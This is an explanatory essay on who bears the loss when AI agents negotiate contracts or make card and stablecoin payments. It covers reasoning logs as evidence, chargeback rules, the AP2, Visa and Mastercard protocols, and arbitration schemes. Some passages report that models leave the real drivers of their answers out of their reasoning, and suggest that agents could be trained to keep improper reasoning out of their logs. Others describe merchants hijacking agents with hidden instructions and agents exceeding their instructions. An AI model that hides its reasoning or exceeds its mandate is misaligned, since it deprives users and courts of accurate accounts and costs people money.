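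So the judge needs to know which system makes this kind of mistake more often. The same reasoning applies to Horizon. Most of its entries were no doubt correct, but prosecutions began with shortfalls, which is where the errors would show up.

### A contract that two bots closed overnight

Even when both parties accept the record of what their agents agreed, they may disagree about what the words mean. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, the contracts scholar David Hoffman imagines a buyer's purchasing bot and a supplier's sales bot that settle terms and clear payment while everyone is asleep. When something goes wrong months later, each company says the contract puts the loss on the other, and the wording supports both readings.

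If people had negotiated the deal, lawyers would question them. The agents' reasoning logs look like a substitute, and perhaps a better one, because the models wrote them at the time. Several legal rules give lawyers a reason to ask for these logs. Whether a party performed in good faith can depend on whether it was honest. A defence of mistake, or a claim that unforeseen events made performance impracticable, can depend on what someone knew when the contract was made.

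Dan Gervais and John Nay think this search is misguided. In *The Phantom Agent*, as Hoffman summarises it, they argue that contracts depend on what a party's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, and that courts have never needed to know what the party was thinking. A famous 1954 Virginia case, *Lucy v. Zehmer*, supports their position. A farmer signed a note selling his land for $50,000 and later said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. On this view, two agents that exchange "offer" and "accepted" have made a contract, and nobody has to ask what either thought.

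Hoffman partly agrees but makes two objections. First, even in *Lucy*, it mattered that the buyer believed the offer was serious, since a person who knows an offer is a joke cannot enforce it. Second, and more importantly, the outward test is better at showing that the parties are bound than at showing what they are bound to. When the words fairly support two readings, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood. A South Carolina court said in 1962 that the aim was to find out what the parties would have said about the disputed phrase when they made the contract.

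Gervais and Nay are probably right about most deals, because most disputes do not depend on truly ambiguous language. Hoffman accepts that such cases may be rare and that companies may make them rarer by using terms a machine can read in only one way. But when they arise, the outward test can fail to settle the dispute.

### Two ships called Peerless

In the classic example, the 1864 English case *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, a merchant agreed to sell cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were leaving Bombay, one in October and the other in December. The seller sent the cotton on the December ship, and the buyers refused to take it, saying they had meant the October one. Nothing in the contract pointed to either ship, and the court ruled for the buyers. Lawyers usually read the case to mean that there was no contract, because each side had attached a different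 meaning to the same word and neither meaning was more reasonable.

In the valve dispute, replying "Agreed, please proceed" to a message with two prices could have the same effect if neither agent had reason to know which order the other meant. Under the standard restatement of American contract law, however, a party that knew what the other meant is bound by that meaning, provided the other did not know of a different one. If the seller's agent realised that the buyer wanted 1,000, the contract is for 1,000 and the buyer owes $40,000.

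A reasoning log could decide a case on this point. A line in the seller's log such as "they probably want 1,000, but I'll book the larger order" would severely damage the seller's case.

Without such a line, courts fall back on rules for breaking ties. One rule reads ambiguous words against whoever wrote them. It helps less here than it might seem, because the seller's agent wrote a clear two-price quote and the buyer's agent wrote the ambiguous reply. Hoffman also considers the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that judges should choose the reading that makes the best sense of everything around the text, like a novelist continuing a book that others began. Judges often do this by looking at earlier dealings and the customs of a trade, but two agents that have met once, overnight, have no earlier dealings to look at. Hoffman therefore worries that a kind of case that law teachers treat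 as an oddity could become common between agents.

### What the logs leave out

A reasoning log is useful only if it contains what drove the decision. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to test questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When the model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether the hint appeared in its written reasoning. Hoffman reports that, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it did only about a quarter of the time. That model is long out of date, but the result still shows that a court can infer little from something's absence from a log.

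Suppose a judge thinks the seller's agent was equally likely to have noticed or missed the ambiguity in "Agreed, please proceed", and that an agent that noticed it would mention it in its log a quarter of the time, while one that missed it never would. If the log does not mention the ambiguity, the chance that the agent noticed it falls from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent, so the judge has learned very little.

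A line in the log that mentions the ambiguity is much better evidence. It shows that the point was already in the text the model was working from when it wrote its reply, though it may not reveal why the agent accepted. Such a line may be enough under a rule that depends on what a party knew, if the court is willing to count an agent's processing as its principal's knowledge.

Hoffman does not assume that the logs will improve, because incentives can also push reasoning out of the text a model shows. A company that trained its purchasing agent to keep improper reasoning out of its log could get a clean log without changing the agent's conduct. If courts start to rely on reasoning logs, companies will have a motive to do this. It would be hard to prove, because nobody would have edited the log, and a signed log would pass every check.

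American courts may also admit reasoning logs with little scrutiny. The drafting committee thinks the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements, probably does not apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Draft Rule 707 probably would not apply either, because an agent's account of its own decision is not much like an expert opinion. A party might then need to prove only that the log is genuine, not that the reasoning in it led to the deal.

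### Asking the agent afterwards

If the log is unhelpful, a lawyer could ask the agent why it accepted. A language model uses a very large set of numbers to turn text into more text. Negotiating a contract does not normally change those numbers, so only the text somebody saved remains after the exchange. To question the agent, the lawyer has to give it the saved messages along with the question. The model then writes an explanation that fits those messages, much as it would for a deal it had no part in. A different model could write an equally convincing explanation from the same messages.

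Hoffman calls the model's answer "a fresh sentence" and points out that tomorrow's may be different. Human witnesses also rebuild their memories, sometimes badly, but they were there and may remember something that isn't in any document. Research has found that models can report their own internal states to some extent, though Hoffman describes this ability as limited and unreliable. Even if it were perfect, the lawyer would learn only what the model is doing while it answers, not what it did during the deal months ago.

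Older programs do not have this problem. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett imagined contracts in which software would fill the gaps instead of courts. Hoffman notes that they had in mind a deterministic program. When two such programs traded with each other in *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore cryptocurrency case, the judges could ask what the programmer knew.

Running an agent again can still produce some evidence. An expert could give the buyer's agent its original instructions and the two-price quote 200 times and record what it orders each time. If it ordered 1,000 valves in 190 of the runs, the buyer's account of what its agent meant would be more plausible, though the agent might have done something else on the night. The expert would need the same version of the model, which its supplier may have withdrawn. The parties should also agree on the number of runs in advance so that neither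 can stop when it likes the result.

### A clause to keep the reasoning out

Companies can avoid much of this argument by agreeing beforehand to disregard reasoning logs. Hoffman has drafted a clause that makes the final signed order conclusive evidence of the terms. Under the clause, prompts, settings, logs and reasoning are not part of the contract, and neither side may demand them or use them to interpret it. Both sides also accept that any later explanation of an agent's reasoning may not reflect the real basis for what it did. If a court admits the material anyway, the parties ask it to give the material no weight.

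The clause has broad exceptions. Parties can still use the material to prove fraud, or to prove that a party deliberately made its agent create or hide a record. They can also use it to show whether the signed order is genuine and complete, and whether an agent had authority. The clause does not apply to defences that parties cannot legally give up, such as illegality, or where a court orders disclosure.

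Much of the valve dispute would fall within those exceptions. If the companies disagree about whether the buyer's agent ever accepted 10,000 valves, they are disputing whether the seller's order is genuine, so the logs are admitted. They are also admitted if the buyer says its agent had no authority to spend more than $50,000. The clause would exclude the logs if both companies accepted that the record was complete and argued only about what "Agreed, please proceed" meant, which is when a court has the least other evidence.

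This is a sensible trade for reasoning logs, which can easily omit what matters. The clause is harder to defend for prompts and settings. If the buyer's manager told the agent to "order 1,000 valves", a dated copy of that instruction is good evidence of what the buyer meant, and it does not depend on a model's description of its own reasoning. The instruction should not bind the seller, who could not see it, but in a case like *Raffles* it would help to show that the two sides had different things in mind. A narrower clause could exclude the reasoning logs but keep the instructions.

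People at the two companies should sign the clause before their agents start to negotiate, whatever it excludes. If the clause appears only in the order the agents produced, a company that denies the contract exists will also deny agreeing to the clause.

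## Card payments: who pays when a shopping agent exceeds its instructions

When someone's AI agent buys shoes by card, the card networks' rules let the buyer dispute the purchase, even though the buyer won't have negotiated a clause about evidence with the shop. US federal law gives the buyer further rights. Disputes are resolved quickly because nobody tries to establish everything that happened, and either side loses if it misses its deadline for submitting evidence.

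### How a chargeback moves the money

Suppose a customer pays $119 for shoes by card and then disputes the payment with the bank that issued the card. If the complaint fits one of the card network's dispute categories, the issuing bank credits the customer and takes the $119 back from the merchant's bank. The merchant's bank then takes it from the merchant, usually with a fee.

The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence, such as the order and proof of delivery. If the evidence satisfies the issuing bank, the merchant gets the money back. If it doesn't, the banks can ask the network to decide, but the loser typically pays a fee of several hundred dollars, which is more than the $119 in dispute. Most small disputes therefore end after one exchange of evidence.

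Under the card networks' rules, customers usually have about 120 days to dispute a purchase, and merchants usually have 30 to 45 days to respond. A merchant that doesn't respond loses the dispute even if it did nothing wrong. Federal law sets separate deadlines for the customer's rights against the issuing bank. The customer generally has to report an error within 60 days of the statement that shows it, and a credit card issuer then has at most 90 days to resolve it.

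### Unauthorised, not as described, or beyond instructions

The simplest complaint is that the customer never authorised the purchase, for example because a thief used the card number. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, federal law typically limits the customer's loss to $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, and the card networks' rules usually reduce it to zero. The merchant pays unless it can prove that the customer authorised the purchase.

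When goods are not as described, for example when the customer agreed to buy blue shoes and the merchant sent red ones, the customer has to explain the difference and normally has to try to settle with the merchant first.

An agent that exceeds its instructions fits neither category well. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The customer let the agent spend the money, and the airline supplied what the agent ordered.

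The customer's position depends partly on the type of card. A credit card purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. For debit cards, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, requires actual authority. This stricter test protects customers much less than it could, because the official commentary on the rule makes a customer who gives a card to a relative or colleague fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

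Nobody has settled whether the commentary applies to software. Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues write in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that Regulation E leaves open what happens when an AI agent violates the consumer's instructions. The rule refers to a transfer initiated by a "person", which software is not. A bank could argue that the customer made the payment using the agent as a tool, or that the company running the agent is the person to whom the customer gave the card. Either argument would probably leave the customer liable.

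For both kinds of card, a payment counts as unauthorised only if the customer also got no benefit from it. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that this could be hard to show after an agent buys 260 of an item, since the customer has the goods. The firm also asks whether customers could claim they were tricked into giving the agent their card details. That might work against a dishonest provider, but not after an ordinary malfunction, which isn't fraud.

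Credit cards have one advantage, which is that the customer can raise many claims against the issuing bank as well as the merchant. This right applies if the purchase cost more than $50 and took place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of home, and the customer has not yet paid for it. It is debatable where an online purchase takes place. The right also does not help the customer if the merchant did exactly what the agent asked.

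### Google's Agent Payments Protocol, step by step

A mandate is a signed record of what a user allowed an agent to buy, and within what limits. It gives the merchant evidence of authorisation when no person pressed the "buy" button. Google announced the best-known system for creating mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each starts as an "open" mandate, which sets limits, and becomes "closed" when the agent applies it to one purchase.

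If the user is away when the agent buys, the system creates these records:

| Record | Main contents | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | Acceptable products and merchants, the maximum price, the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves |
| Checkout, or cart | Products, price and any delivery and return terms | The merchant |
| Closed checkout mandate | A hash of that exact cart | The agent |
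| Closed payment mandate | Amount, payee, card and the same hash | The agent |
| Receipts | Whether the order and the payment succeeded | The merchant for the order, its payment processor for the payment |

The agent drafts the limits, but deterministic code has to run the screen where the user approves them. Otherwise, a model that makes an error or is hijacked could show the user one limit and get the user's signature on another. After signing, the user leaves and the agent looks for a suitable product.

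When the agent has found a product, the merchant signs the cart and the agent signs the closed mandates. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits before it releases a payment token. The merchant checks the cart against the user's product limits, and its processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart. The process is simpler if the user is present at the end, because the user approves the final cart directly.

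These checks work for errors that code can detect. If the mandate allows one pair of shoes, a merchant that follows the protocol must refuse an order for ten pairs. The same check would stop an order for 10,000 valves under a mandate for 1,000.

AP2 does much less to ensure that the agent chooses well. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from hijacking one. A cheating merchant might therefore still persuade an agent to buy bad shoes, but the user would lose no more than the spending limit.

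The standard limits cover products, merchants, amounts, cards, dates and repeat purchases, but not whether the user can return the goods or whether they will fit. Davis Wright Tremaine's 2025 description of the first version listed refundability among the limits. Developers can still add such a limit, but a merchant's software must reject any limit it does not recognise. A "returnable goods only" limit would therefore block many purchases until the user came back to confirm them, which is inconvenient but safe.

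### What Mastercard and Visa add

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also gives the agent a signed record of the user's limits. Mastercard designed it to work on other payment networks too, and has published the specification and sample software. Each party sees only what it needs to verify the authorisation or resolve a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. So the merchant's system could check that a product is within the user's limits without seeing the other products the user was willing to accept.

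Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* deal mainly with identity and are meant to help merchants tell Visa-approved agents from malicious bots. An approved agent signs its requests to the merchant's website. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent states whether it intends to browse or buy, indicates whether the customer has an account with the merchant, and can include payment details. The merchant checks the signature against Visa's registry. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* shows a request that expires after an hour and includes a one-time code, so that nobody can copy and reuse it.

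This kind of signature proves less about the user than a mandate does. According to *Visa TAP Integration*, a guide from Legal Context Protocol, a separate project on legal terms for agents, the agent signs the customer and payment data separately from the request but with the same key. These signatures show that an approved agent sent the data, not that the user agreed to a $120 limit. The first specifications, in October 2025, covered only Visa's own network, but Visa promised to work with other standards.

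The three systems may converge. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association best known for passkeys, began work on standards for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the working group.

### Shoes in the wrong width

A runner tells her agent to buy "running shoes under $120". Her profile in the app lists her size as women's 9 wide. The agent drafts a mandate with a maximum of $119.99 and a list of acceptable shoes, but one product code on the list is for a standard-width shoe. She approves the mandate on her phone without noticing the error.

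The merchant's sales agent offers that pair for $119 in total, as a final sale with no returns. Her agent accepts. The shoes arrive, they are too narrow, and the merchant refuses to take them back.

The purchase passes every check in AP2. The product is on the list and the price is under the limit. That limit applies to the final amount, so an extra $8 for delivery would have stopped the sale. The records prove that the runner approved these limits, that her agent stayed within them and that the merchant offered this cart. If the cart included the return policy, as the cart in AP2's shoe example does, the records also prove that her agent had the "no returns" term before it accepted.

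The records do not prove that the runner wanted a standard width. The standard fields leave out her original request and her profile, so they cannot show whether the agent misread her size or never looked at it. They also leave out the conversation between the two agents. If the sales agent wrote "these run wide" but the merchant's cart listed only a product code, her most useful evidence would be in those messages.

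Her bank may not have the list of shoes. The payment mandate it can obtain shows the amount, the payee and a hash of the cart, but the checkout mandate goes to the merchant. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records, how a bank gets them or how to decide the dispute. Its documentation suggests that a card network could compare the checkout mandate with the customer's complaint, and says automatic retrieval would be very useful.

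Small changes to the facts lead to different results:

| What happened | Runner's best argument | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| A thief, not her agent, bought the shoes | She never authorised the purchase | Merchant, or the issuing bank if the merchant can show that the bank approved the buyer's identity |
| Her agent chose a standard width that the mandate allowed | The agent did not follow her profile | Runner, unless the agent's provider compensates her |
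| The mandate allowed only wide shoes, but the merchant sold a standard width | The merchant could see that the sale was outside her limits | Merchant |
| The sales agent described the shoes as wide | The shoes were not as described | Merchant, if she has the message |
| The merchant did not disclose its return policy | She had no notice that she could not return them | Probably the merchant |

In the original version, she loses $119, less whatever she can get by reselling the shoes. No one stole from her, the merchant delivered what her agent ordered, and her signature covers the product. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion standard for online shopping, describes the checkout mandate as protection for the business. Here it does protect the merchant, who might have lost this dispute for lack of proof before mandates existed.

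The third row helps customers most, because a merchant that received the runner's limits could hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority to exceed them. If she used a debit card, the bank might still cite the commentary about cards given to other people, and she would then have to rely on the network's rules.

The last row depends on whether a merchant can disclose its return restrictions to the agent alone, which the existing rules did not have to address. The networks generally let customers dispute a refused return if the merchant failed to disclose its restrictions properly. A customer shopping for herself might have seen "final sale" above the button, but the merchant's system may have shown it only to her agent. If the law treats the agent as her tool, telling the agent is probably enough, and the merchant would win the dispute.

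### Who wants whom to pay

Banks have started to put the risk on customers. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported on 24 November that the bank had updated its online terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do with their money. Federal law does not let customers sign away their rights under Regulation E, so the bank would still owe a refund if a court decided that a debit payment was unauthorised. The new term matters more in unsettled cases, where it might discourage customers from complaining.

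Other major banks are moving to stop agents from accessing customers' accounts, and lawyers expect lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. The banks also have a practical reason to do so. Two industry leaders quoted in Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026) said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. A group of global banks also warned of safety risks in principles it published in September, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

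The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, held a panel on the subject at its annual conference in November. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported that the panellists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had authorised an agent to do, since a bank may see only what the agent spent. They also noted that an agent sent to buy one thing could gain more access to a bank account than it needs. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

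Making the agent's provider pay would give the companies that can improve the software a reason to do so. This would work well for the runner if her profile clearly gave her shoe width, but less well if she had asked only for "running shoes under $120" and complained about the width afterwards, because the provider would be paying for failing to follow an instruction she never gave. Providers would also need to store the original requests, which AP2 withholds from the merchant for privacy.

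Agent providers have mostly avoided the problem by asking for approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in mid-November, requires the user to approve every purchase. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms leave returns to merchants and preserve customers' existing rights to dispute card payments. The Future of Privacy Forum also suggests that providers keep logs of what an agent did and why. Such a log could help the runner show that her agent ignored her profile, but the company she was blaming would hold it.

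Merchants want proof they can use to contest chargebacks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants without such proof to block agents with the same tools they use against fraud. Even with a mandate, a merchant may worry about customers who regret a purchase and blame the agent. Consumer groups have long argued that Regulation E should cover people who were tricked into making a payment themselves. A similar problem arises when a merchant tricks an agent with a hidden instruction, and it is harder because the customer never saw the lie.

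Wagman proposes to put each loss on whoever could have prevented it most easily. In the runner's case that might be her agent's provider, since the agent could have taken a few seconds to ask, "Is a standard width all right? You can't return these." The merchant could have asked too, because AP2 lets a merchant bring the user back to confirm a purchase if it is unsure it can meet the user's needs.

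It will be difficult to get anyone to adopt the rule. Wagman thinks private standards will not allocate the loss well because every company involved in setting them would rather somebody else paid it. That is a fair worry about a working group chaired by card companies, although the card industry has set a similar rule before. When chip cards were introduced, it made whichever side had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. That rule was easy to apply because a shop either had a chip reader or did not, whereas it is harder to judge whether an agent should have asked another question.

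Congress has not settled the matter either. At a June 2026 hearing, Representative Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for cases where a payment negotiated between two agents goes wrong. The Bank Policy Institute published the exchange as *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

### Payments nobody can reverse

A card payment is a "pull" payment, in which the merchant asks the customer's bank for money and the network can send it back. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Paying with them is a "push" payment, because the sender transfers the tokens directly. Once the transfer is final, there is no issuing bank that can take the money back.

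Programs can already pay each other this way. Under x402, a standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, an agent requests something from a website, such as a page of data. The site replies with a price, and the agent resends the request with a signed payment attached. The site then checks the payment and supplies the data. The exchange takes seconds and requires no account or card.

If the runner's agent had paid $119 in stablecoins, the merchant would have the money, and she would have to sue or persuade the merchant to refund her. With a card, the merchant has to produce evidence to recover the money. A stablecoin company can sometimes freeze tokens, for example under a court order, but it will not do so for a dispute about shoe width. Klungness and colleagues add that Regulation E's protections have not been extended to payments made entirely in cryptocurrency. The GENIUS Act, the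 US law on stablecoin issuers, does not deal with purchases by AI, according to Forkast.

Some payments combine a bank transfer with a stablecoin payment. A customer's agent might use $119 from a bank account to buy stablecoins, then send them to a merchant. Regulation E could cover the transfer out of the bank account, but it might not cover the payment to the merchant, which is the one the customer wants to undo.

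Spending limits are therefore more important for stablecoins, because they have to work before the money leaves. AP2 supports stablecoin payments, so a mandate can still set a limit and later prove that a payment broke it. But proof is of limited use if nobody can return the money. This hardly matters for a one-cent page of data, since any dispute would cost more than the loss. For larger purchases, the two sides could leave the money with a third party until the goods arrive. This again raises the question of what the third party should do when the agents disagree, as with the $428 that an escrow agent kept because its instructions covered neither outcome.

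### Why business contracts need something else

Chargebacks show why it is useful to decide in advance who loses when evidence is missing. If the merchant cannot show what the runner authorised, it has to give the money back, and her bank does not have to find out what happened inside her agent. This gives merchants a strong reason to collect evidence before a dispute starts.

Merchants can tolerate losing some chargebacks unfairly because they can spread the cost across their sales. If a shop sells 1,000 pairs of shoes at $119 and unfairly loses chargebacks on 1 per cent of them, it loses $1,190, which it can recover by charging about $1.20 more per pair. A valve maker that unfairly loses a dispute over a single $380,000 order cannot spread the loss this way.

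The valve companies also have no bank that could move the money back, because the buyer has not paid. Businesses usually pay for an order of that size by bank transfer after they get an invoice. With merchant fees of 2.5 per cent, a card payment would cost the seller $9,500. The consumer protections would not help the buyer, because Regulation E covers consumers' accounts and most of the credit card rules exclude business purchases.

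A chargeback also settles only the payment, not the terms of the contract, so a merchant that loses one can still sue the customer for the price. Suing is rarely worth the trouble over an order of shoes, so the chargeback usually ends the dispute. If the order were for 10,000 valves, the loser would probably go to court, and a fast first decision would have saved little.

Two companies could still borrow part of the idea. Their framework contract could give the seller ten days to produce an order signed by the buyer's agent. If the seller could not produce one, it would have to collect the goods at its own expense. That would be a fair default for standard valves, which the seller can sell to someone else. It would be much harsher on the seller for valves made to the buyer's design, so the seller should insist on seeing the signed order before making them.

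## The Legal Context Protocol, Internet Court and other proposals for arbitration between agents

Arbitration is slower than a chargeback but usually faster than a lawsuit. The parties agree, normally in their contract, to let a private decision-maker, called an arbitrator, settle any dispute. The arbitrator considers both sides' evidence and issues a decision called an award. If the loser does not pay, a court will usually enforce the award, and it will not reopen the case just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong.

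Several organisations have published plans to adapt arbitration to deals between AI agents. The Legal Context Protocol preserves the terms of a deal so that human arbitrators and judges can apply them later. Internet Court lets AI models decide the dispute. The draft Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol uses code when signed records are enough to settle the dispute, and arbitrators when someone must judge whether the work met the terms. The organisations behind these plans sell arbitration or related software. Their published documents do not describe these systems deciding any real dispute between two companies' agents.

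### The file an agent reads

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers arbitrations, launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company. The founding contributors included Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair, according to the press release reproduced in Cejvan (2026), *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*.

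A business that adopts the protocol puts a small file at a fixed address on its website so that agents can find it. The only required entry is the address of the document that contains the legal terms. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires this document to be a separate file that anyone can download, not a section of a web page.

Businesses can also publish a hash of the terms. Four Pillars, a research firm that says it may hold cryptocurrencies it writes about, describes how an agent uses the hash. Suppose the valve seller's agent quotes a price and includes the hash. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes the hash itself and stops if the two hashes differ. If they match, it saves a copy of the terms and pays, and the receipt contains the same hash. If the seller later shortens its return period from 30 days to seven and claims that the shorter period always applied,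 the buyer can show that the new document's hash differs from the one on the receipt.

The protocol has four levels. The table follows Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, which dates from a preview published before the launch.

| Level | What the seller publishes | What it can prove | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address of the terms | Where an agent could find them | Whether the terms have changed, and whether buying counts as consent |
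| 2 | A hash of the terms | The exact text on offer | Whether the buyer consented |
| 3 | A request for the buyer's signature | That the holder of the buyer's key accepted that text | Whether the agent had authority |
| 4 | A dispute procedure, a jurisdiction and contacts | Which procedure the parties chose | Whether a court will enforce the choice |

Level 1 relies on a doctrine that American lawyers call browsewrap, under which someone can accept a website's terms just by using the site, without clicking on anything, if the terms were easy to find. Courts developed the doctrine for people, and the appendix acknowledges that no binding decision extends it to an agent buying without human review.

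### What the protocol leaves to others

The protocol's makers acknowledge some of its limits. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that it makes an agreement provable but "does not make an agreement enforceable". Bridget McCormack, the association's president, adds in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that it does not address model errors or agents that hallucinate having authority. The protocol also does not require sellers to include a dispute clause.

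McCormack gives an example from a paper she wrote with David Hoffman. Over a weekend, a configuration error causes a manufacturer's purchasing agent to accept 12,000 deals with a clause that makes the manufacturer cover claims against its suppliers, even when a supplier was at fault. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices, which ratifies most of the deals before anyone notices the clause.

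A reliable record would shorten the lawsuits that followed, but mostly by proving the suppliers' case, since the hashes would show that the terms had always included the clause. The manufacturer would have benefited more from an agent that read the terms and refused them, which the protocol makes possible by putting the terms where the agent can find them before it pays.

In the valve dispute, a hash of the seller's standard terms would not help much, because the companies disagree about the quantity and the price. The protocol also allows terms written for a single deal. If the seller's agent had produced a file stating "10,000 valves, $38 each, $380,000 in total", the buyer's agent could have noticed the mismatch. But the hash normally becomes part of the record when the buyer pays, and the valve buyer has not paid. The companies would need Level 3, where the buyer's signature covers the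 details of the agreement as well as the hash. This would have much the same effect as a signed order form.

Adoption is easy, since a business only has to publish one file. However, Four Pillars points out that no one is required to do so, and that a seller takes on the burden now for a benefit it gets only if there is a dispute. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which run some of the main systems for agent payments, were not founding contributors and could add similar features to their own products. The makers have listed supporters but have not reported how many websites publish the file.

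The association has a commercial interest too, because it charges for arbitrations and so benefits when contracts name its rules. McCormack argues that it is a credible neutral because it is a nonprofit with no stake in the volume of transactions. The sample file in a March 2026 version of the Legal Context Protocol named the association's commercial rules and catalogue of services, while a later version leaves the provider blank. In 2025, the association and Integra Ledger also began offering a document registration service together (American Arbitration Association, *AAA and Integra Ledger Launch Blockchain Document Authentication*, 2025).

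The association uses AI in its own arbitrations. According to McKinsey, which helped build its AI arbitrator, the software reviews filings, breaks claims into individual arguments and drafts awards, and a human arbitrator oversees each step.

### Internet Court

Internet Court uses no human arbitrator. A group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched it on 10 July 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), which discloses a business tie to a company it covers. GenLayer is a blockchain network on which AI models vote on questions that need judgement. The promoters argue that agents will disagree at machine speed, while the average civil case in the United States takes 344 days.

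*internetcourt* (2026), an instruction file that Internet Court published for agents in March, shows how an earlier version works. Suppose a buyer's agent orders 10,000 labelled images for $500. It creates an agreement, puts $500 in escrow and writes a statement for the judges to test, such as "The supplier delivered fewer than 10,000 labelled images." The buyer wins if the evidence supports the statement, and the supplier wins if the evidence contradicts it. The buyer's agent also writes guidelines for the judges and rules about evidence, and the supplier's agent then accepts the agreement.

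After delivery, each agent can propose who should win. If they agree, the escrow pays out at once. Otherwise either agent can raise a dispute, and each side gets one chance to submit evidence. The evidence must be plain text, without files or links, and the sample agreement limits each side to 10,000 characters. The deadline is seven days unless the parties set a different one. The AI models then decide for one side or find the evidence insufficient.

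If the evidence is insufficient, the money goes to whoever created the agreement. In this example that is the buyer, so a supplier that delivered good images but explained itself badly could go unpaid. A supplier should check this rule before accepting. If only one side submits evidence, anyone can trigger a decision by default, but the instruction file does not specify who wins.

GenLayer's general rules allow appeals, as its *Appeals Process* describes. The appealing party puts up a bond, which it may lose if the appeal fails. New models join the original ones, first to decide whether to reopen the case and then to vote on a new decision. The number of models doubles in each further round. According to GenLayer's *Finality*, a decision becomes final once a limited appeal period ends. Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents* reports that up to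 1,500 models can take part and that a verdict takes minutes. In the March version, though, each side submits evidence only once, so the models added on appeal would judge the case on the same evidence.

There is little sign of real use so far. The March version runs on a test network with imitation money, and the catalogue that hosts the instruction file showed four installations. Unchained's more recent summary still described GenLayer as not yet live.

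### The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

In September, *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) set out a more detailed procedure. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. An individual draft like this one is not an adopted standard and expires after six months unless its author renews it. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which would choose the pool of arbitrators.

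In the shoe dispute, signed records could prove what the runner's agent bought, but not that it was what she wanted. To deal with such cases, Stone separates two kinds of dispute:

- Code settles a dispute if signed records contain the answer. Examples are a broken hash chain, an agent whose permission had expired, and a purchase outside the limits that the buyer had signed.
- Arbitrators settle a dispute about whether the work was good enough, what an unclear requirement meant, or whether something that met the written terms was still unfit for its purpose.

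Code can settle more disputes if the parties write their requirements as tests. A program can check that "the file contains at least 10,000 rows", but not that "the research is thorough". Stone cites figures from Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, showing that unclear requirements were the main issue in about 40 per cent of cases. The draft therefore treats settling more than 90 per cent of disputes automatically as a target that depends on how well people write their requirements. It calls for a 90-day trial before general release.

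Only principals can file a dispute, although an agent can warn its principal that something looks wrong. A principal can also delegate filing in advance, for instance to its lawyers. The payment stays in escrow in the meantime. These are the main fees and time limits:

| | Middle tier, up to $1,000 | Top tier, any larger deal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the deal, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the deal, from $50 to $1,000 |
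| Arbitrators | AI panel | Human panel |
| Decision due within | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

The lowest tier is for instant transactions and allows no disputes. An appeal costs one and a half times the original fee and goes to five new arbitrators, four of whom must agree.

The draft contradicts itself about what happens when arbitrators miss their deadline. Under its table of fees and time limits, the buyer gets the money back, but its text recommends that the escrow hold the money while a new panel takes over. The rule in the text is better, because under the table a buyer with a bad case could win by overloading the arbitrators.

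In Stone's example, a small company's agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, when the company wanted Portland, Oregon. The company's order said only "Portland". The company pays $25 to file a dispute, and an AI panel awards it $175 of the room price and the hotel $75. The company also gets half of its fee back, so it loses $87.50 in total.

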